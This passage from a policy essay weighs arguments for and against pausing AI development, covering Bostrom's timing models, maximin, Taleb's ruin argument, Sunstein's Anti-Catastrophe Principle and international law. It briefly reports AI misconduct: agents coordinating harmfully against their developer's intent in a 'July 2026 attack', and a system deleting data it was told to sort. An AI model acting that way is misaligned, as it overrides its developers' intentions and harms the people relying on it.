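Two Washington think tanks have defended similar defaults. In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole write that consumer protection, civil rights and product recall laws already apply to AI, and that governments can develop new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". This is close to More's rule that proven threats take priority over hypothetical ones. They also warn that a unilateral halt could weaken democracies against China, and note that the Soviet Union rapidly developed biological weapons despite a treaty. That treaty had no inspections, so the example is stronger evidence against an unverified pause than against a verified one.

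*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), Bronwyn Howell's report for the American Enterprise Institute, discusses regulation in general rather than a pause. Howell argues that rules derived from the precautionary principle, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, were designed for older "big data" systems and are poorly suited to large language models. She prefers separate rules for specific applications. She cites the political scientist Giandomenico Majone for the criticism that the principle lacks a sound logical foundation. A government could accept her advice about applications and still pause the training of the most powerful models, since a model in training has no specific application yet.

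### Delay costs lives

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes this argument most bluntly. His *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress and claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole make it more soberly. They heard at the Cleveland Clinic about AI that can detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and warn that a pause might delay such advances.

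In an online discussion organised by the Human+ AI Project on 9 January 2026, Max More said that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AI could help, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards. More's point about ageing needs numbers to support it, but it doesn't need the proactionary principle or any rule about the burden of proof.

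Bostrom supplies some. He considers only the interests of people now alive. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, because doing nothing is dangerous too: about 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching increases life expectancy when

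(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 percent. This is the point at which the gamble stops lengthening the average life, which is different from a level of risk that anyone ought to accept. It also depends on the size of the prize. If success added only 20 years, the same formula would put the limit at 33 percent.

That model allows only a choice between now and never. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year, the best wait under his formula is about eight months. If the risk halves each year, the best wait is about two and a half years. If it falls by less than about 9 percent of its value a year, it is best not to wait.

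In later models Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because they can then study that system directly. In these models, the best plan is often to build such a system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, and wait longer if it keeps failing safety tests. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on such a pause and sees more dangers in a government moratorium, but he endorses no particular policy.

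A simpler sum, meant only as an illustration, shows what a one-year pause would have to achieve. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.75 percent of the world's population each year. Suppose that success would end such deaths and that launching today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. Someone alive now has an 80 percent chance of surviving an immediate launch. If developers wait a year, she has a 99.25 percent chance of living through the wait, and then faces a new risk *r* at launch. The pause improves her chances if

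0.9925 × (1 − *r*) > 0.80,

which means that *r* must be below about 19.4 percent. So the pause pays for people now alive if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

Bostrom's own model makes pauses harder to justify. It assumes an average of 40 remaining years of life and ignores age, which gives everyone a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. The pause would then have to cut the risk by about 2 points. But death rates rise steeply with age and most people are not old, so far fewer than 2.5 percent would die in the next year. For a short pause, his assumption overstates the deaths about threefold. In the case where a 20 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a recommended wait of eight months. With the actual death rate, it would give roughly ten years, even allowing for the ageing of the population.

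The calculation compares two risks and produces an answer, so it does not show paralysis. The strong precautionary principle would forbid both the launch and the delay, but someone who opposes a pause because of the deaths it would cause is doing cost-benefit analysis. On these figures, that person has to claim that a year's pause would reduce the risk by less than 0.6 points. If Belrose is right that a pause would make AI more dangerous, that claim is true, and the pause fails the cost-benefit test whatever the death rate.

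The sum also assumes that the pause ends on time. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would probably destroy the momentum of investment in AI and that restarting would be difficult. Bostrom also worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks an extremely long halt is unlikely, because people won't forget about such a valuable technology. She is probably right, but most people now alive would miss the benefits if a halt lasted several decades.

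All of these calculations leave out future generations. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that the paper omits important factors, and in a reply to a critic he says he would not argue that its focus on existing people is the correct moral view. He also cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile on an impersonal view if they lower existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the new paper as a case for accelerationism, the view that developers should build AI as fast as possible, and calls that position abhorrent. The label only partly fits, because Bostrom advises reaching the final stage quickly but supports a pause once developers get there.

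Including future people makes a pause easier to justify, because extinction would prevent them from living, while a year's delay would harm them very little. If the loss of all future generations counted only as much as the deaths of everyone now alive, the one-year pause would need to cut the risk by about 0.3 points instead of 0.6 to be justified.

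## Whether possible catastrophe justifies precaution on AI

Any calculation about an AI pause requires an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and the available estimates are guesses that differ widely. The best case for precaution starts from that ignorance. Defenders of precaution once asked governments to regulate every possible harm, but they now want a special rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein partly agrees with them.

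### Choosing without probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Knightian uncertainty now usually means that people know the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. A roulette player faces risk, while someone betting on whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000 faces uncertainty. The bettor could name a probability if she had to, but the philosopher Jon Elster doubted that anyone would act on it.

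Cost-benefit analysis normally multiplies each outcome by its probability, which can't be done when the probabilities are unknown. One response is to treat all the outcomes as equally likely. Sunstein, in a 2024 paper on Knightian uncertainty, calls this arbitrary, because there is no more reason to assume equal odds than any others. The maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't require probabilities. If option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B to either $50 or a slap on the wrist, maximin favours B.

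As a general rule this is far too timid, since it would favour B even if the bullet were a one in ten million chance. The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suitable only in special circumstances. Stephen Gardiner, who devised the example of the bullet, turned those circumstances into a precautionary principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He would apply maximin when three conditions hold:

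- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little for what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have outcomes they cannot accept.

Gardiner also requires the threat to be credible. He thinks climate change qualifies, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that his principle does not match people's intuitions even about standard cases like climate change, and finds better models in the precautions navigators take.

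When all its conditions hold, the principle is hard to reject but close to trivial, because people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. Sunstein makes this objection and adds that real policies rarely involve such small sacrifices. Rapid cuts in greenhouse gases, for example, would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the condition that people care little for the gains they would give up.

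### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues distinguish harm that stays local from harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be reversed. They call the second kind ruin, after the gambler who loses his whole fortune and can't keep betting. The distinction doesn't depend on how much people value the gains. They accept cost-benefit analysis for local harm, but if an action carries a suspected risk of ruin, they would forbid it unless its proponents can show with near-certainty that it is safe.

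Part of their argument is that small risks of ruin add up when they are repeated. Someone who takes a one in 10,000 chance of ruin will almost certainly survive it. But if she takes 10,000 such chances, the probability of ruin is 63 percent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 percent. Each gamble looks as reasonable as the one before, so someone who accepts small risks of ruin as a policy will keep taking them and will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

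This is a good argument as long as the risks don't shrink. Suppose the first in a series of AI systems carried a 10 percent risk of extinction and each later system carried half the risk of the one before. The total risk would never exceed about 19 percent, however many systems developers built. That is still a terrible risk, but not a certainty, and its size depends on how fast safety improves.

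Taleb and colleagues also argue, much less convincingly, that ruin lasts for all future time, so its harm is in effect infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, answers that treating extinction as infinitely bad is implausible, since people accept some risk of death for the sake of other things. Taleb's argument would also apply to a pause. If a pause had any chance of leading to extinction, its expected harm would be infinite too, and the paralysis objection would return.

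Taleb and colleagues reply to a simpler version of that objection, that nobody could cross a road if precaution were right. They say that one pedestrian's death isn't ruin because it does not spread to everyone else. This answers the road example, but it doesn't address a choice in which both options might end in ruin.

Taleb and colleagues would leave nuclear energy to cost-benefit analysis while its use stays small and local, but would severely limit genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and crossbreed. Sunstein remarks that both now look badly out of date as examples of possible catastrophe. AI seems to fit the theory better than either, because software is easy to copy and the same model can run in many places at once. But Taleb and colleagues also warn against fighting ruin with new interventions, which may create systemic risks of their own, and would rather remove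 the dangerous activity. Halting large training runs would fit that preference, but their warning applies to creating a powerful world authority to enforce the halt.

### Sunstein's exception

Some opponents of AI regulation cite *Laws of Fear*, including the law professor John McGinnis, who uses it to argue against present regulation of AI for existential risks. But *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) points out that the book makes an exception for catastrophes. Sunstein accepts the precautionary principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and calls this an Anti-Catastrophe Principle. There, he writes, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense", though he still wants regulators to use the cheapest means that will work.

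In his 2024 paper, Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and thinks there is no good basis for an answer. In his view, whether regulators should follow maximin (choosing the option with the least bad worst case) depends on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and on what people lose by avoiding it.

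Sunstein illustrates this with a choice between two options whose odds are unknown. The cautious option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and the bolder one has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the cautious option because its worst outcome is better. Sunstein sees no need to follow maximin if 15 is much better than 10 and the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, but it becomes much more attractive if that difference is a matter of life and death.

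The following arithmetic is not in Sunstein's paper. Suppose the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, and the same circumstances would make both options turn out badly. The bold option is then 5 better if things go well and 1 worse if they go badly, so caution is better on average only if the chance of things going badly is above five in six. If the bold option's worst outcome is −600 instead of −6, caution is better on average once that chance exceeds about 0.8 percent. A regulator in that position can choose caution without knowing the exact probability, as long as it knows the probability is not very small.

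Another rule that works without probabilities gives the same pair of answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes minimax regret, under which you choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better the other option would have turned out. When the worst outcome is −6, the maximum regret is 5 for caution and 1 for boldness, so the rule favours boldness. When the worst outcome is −600, the maximum regret for boldness rises to 595 while caution's stays at 5, so the rule favours caution.

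Sunstein calls his method a rough cost-benefit analysis of whether to follow maximin. Druzin and colleagues say that he does not advocate cost-benefit analysis where there is a risk of catastrophe. This may be true of the book, but it doesn't fit the later paper, in which he still weighs costs and benefits and gives up only precise probabilities.

When Sunstein applies the method to AI, he warns that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more", and he tells regulators to consider the best cases too. But he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He includes AI among his examples and accepts that people may take too many precautions as a result.

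### A legal duty to take precautions

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments have a duty, not just permission, to take precautions against AI. In their view, precaution is a general principle of international law and human rights law obliges states to protect life, so states must regulate a technology that might end it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must act with due diligence when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The United Nations Human Rights Committee said in 2019 that a state can violate the right to life by ignoring a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, the committee considered a rise in sea level 10 to 15 years away.

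The weakest step in the argument is extending precaution from the environment to AI. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The Human Rights Committee endorsed the principle by name, but it was addressing environmental dangers. Druzin and colleagues reply that the principle has already spread to public health and that its purpose was always to protect people. This is a reasonable argument for extending the law to AI, but weaker evidence that the law already covers it.

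Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, the duty they describe falls short of a pause. States would have to assess the risks and set up licensing and supervision, but could largely choose their own means. Druzin and colleagues would also keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the products' potential harms, including any threat to human existence. Taken literally, this could delay the products indefinitely. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to read a precautionary approach as reversing it.

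In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a Lawfare article, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) answers writers who think governments should disregard AI's extinction risk because nobody can quantify it. He says that regulators have long acted on uncertain dangers, such as pandemics, and that maximin supports regulating AI now. He called a California bill with basic safety requirements for developers of the most powerful models "a small step in the right direction", but the governor vetoed it 13 days later.

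Tokson also argues that experts can roughly estimate the risk by splitting it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of each. Someone would have to build AI that surpasses humans in general ability, it would have to be misaligned, and it would have to drive humans extinct. Each step has precedents. Computers already beat people at Go, one AI system deleted all the data it was supposed to sort quickly, and other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate.

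These two arguments conflict. If the estimates are reliable, regulators can weigh costs and benefits and don't need maximin. Tokson can keep both arguments only by treating the estimates as a wide range, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) also avoids the conflict, by basing precaution on risk-avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. A case for caution about AI would then hold even if forecasts improved, although people would still have to agree on how much extra weight to give.

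### Catastrophe on both sides

The philosopher Neil Manson argues against what he calls the catastrophe principle, which demands precautions against any activity that might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe. As Turner and Hartzell explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), he compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The classic reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of fear. Manson argues that the precaution itself might likewise lead to catastrophe. An AI pause might delay technology that would have stopped an engineered pandemic, or bring about the permanent tyranny that Belrose fears.

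Gardiner requires threats to be credible, which excludes stories that are merely imaginable, but someone has to decide what counts as credible. Turner and Hartzell argue that if the standard is too low, Manson's objection applies again, and if it is too high, the principle no longer covers the uncertain dangers it was meant for.

Phillips-Robins thinks any sensible threshold amounts to a probability. People might tolerate a 0.01 percent risk of a reactor accident but not a 0.001 percent risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory, and once regulators have such numbers they might as well do cost-benefit analysis. The philosopher David Resnik has a partial answer, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He judges a threat's plausibility by the scientific arguments for it, such as precedent and analogy, which don't have to yield a number. That may be enough to dismiss a fanciful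 danger, but it doesn't help much when there are plausible catastrophes on both sides and someone has to judge which is more likely.

Phillips-Robins also notes that maximin gives no guidance when every policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome. This is a serious problem for using it to defend a temporary AI pause. If extinction was possible before a year's pause, it will still be possible when developers resume. The worst case is the same with or without the pause, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Only a permanent and perfectly enforced ban would rule out the worst case. The argument for a temporary pause is that it would make extinction less likely, but maximin doesn't take likelihood into account.

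Sunstein objects to maximin by imagining a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser but still very bad hazards, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. If it followed maximin, it might spend all its money on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the rest. This is a strong reason not to follow maximin for every hazard. It is a weaker reason to reject precautions on AI alone, because few dangers are as credible and as large, and because a pause would mainly delay benefits rather than use public money. But some of those benefits might be defences against the other hazards.

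### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

AI largely meets the condition that nobody has reliable probabilities. Belrose's estimate is one or two percent, while most experts in a survey that Tokson cites put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. Phillips-Robins would say that regulators have to choose anyway, and that every choice implies a probability. Sunstein's reply to this kind of argument is that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, about cars and strangers, but that this doesn't make the probabilities well founded. He seems right. Still, a range from one percent to somewhere above 10 is bounded uncertainty, and with stakes like those in the −600 example, even the bottom of the range would justify caution.

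The threat is also more credible than when Tokson wrote. One of his examples was a chatbot that insulted and threatened its users. In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents acted together in a harmful way that their developer did not intend. Many extinction scenarios require something like that, though the attack does not show that AI could kill everyone.

Extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome, but AI is a poor fit for the condition that people care little about the gains they would give up, and it meets this condition least well. Bostrom's figure for the years of life that superintelligence could add may be far too high, but even a small part of such a gain would matter to people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Many people would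 put extinction in that class. Bostrom's comparison with a risky heart operation suggests that people do risk their own survival for large gains, though a patient risks only her own life and can refuse the operation.

The answer also depends on the length of the pause. A permanent ban would give up the gains, so it fails Gardiner's condition on the ordinary reading. A one-year pause would only delay the gains for most people, so it comes much closer to meeting the condition, though not for those who would die during that year. But maximin does not favour a temporary pause. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't clearly support either policy, and a temporary pause has to be justified by something like Sunstein's rougher weighing of how much danger it would remove against what it would give up.

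Sunstein's recommendation also applies only if waiting to learn is imprudent, and both sides of this dispute want to wait. Opponents of a pause would delay regulation while they learn from more capable systems, and supporters would delay building those systems while they learn from existing ones. The opponents' plan is reasonable if failures give warning while they are still small, as the July attack did, but imprudent if the first clear evidence of the danger could be an irreversible failure.
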